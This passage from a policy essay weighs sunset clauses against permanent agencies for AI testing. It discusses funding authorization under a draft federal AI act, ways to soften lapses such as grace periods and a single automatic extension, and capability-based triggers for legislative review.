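Supporters of an expiring agency can reply that a permanent one may keep running tests that no longer matter, and that its managers have little reason to admit it. A deadline can push an agency to improve, as it has in Texas. But Congress can demand a thorough outside review without threatening to close the agency, and it already sets the agency's funding every year. AISI's multi-year budget helped it hire, and its American counterpart already faces too much uncertainty.

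The Great American AI Act would authorize money for the center only for fiscal 2027 to 2029. That authorization would end in September 2029, a few months before the ban on state laws would expire if the draft became law in early 2027. Congress often funds programs whose authorization has expired, so the center would probably stay open, but it would be in a weaker position to ask for money just as Congress needed its advice about the states.

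Lawmakers can reduce the harm done when a rule expires. Texas gives an agency a year to close. CNAS notes that under Section 702, another surveillance law with a sunset, the government may be able to keep using existing approvals during a lapse but could not seek new ones. An AI law could likewise protect everything a company did while the law was in force, or be extended automatically for six months if Congress had not voted by the deadline. The law should allow only one such extension, because repeated automatic extensions would make it permanent in practice.

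A permanent testing agency could also help Congress rely less on fixed dates. The law could require a review within 90 days if, for example, an open-weight model passed a named hacking test, or if the length of tasks the best models can complete had doubled twice since the last review. The second condition would lead to a review every 9 to 16 months, based on AISI's two doubling times. Whoever measures these conditions would control when a review starts, and the American center has stopped publishing its results, while the NSA's threshold is secret. The agency would therefore have to publish its measurements, and Congress should name a second body, such as its own auditors, that could start the review if the agency did not.
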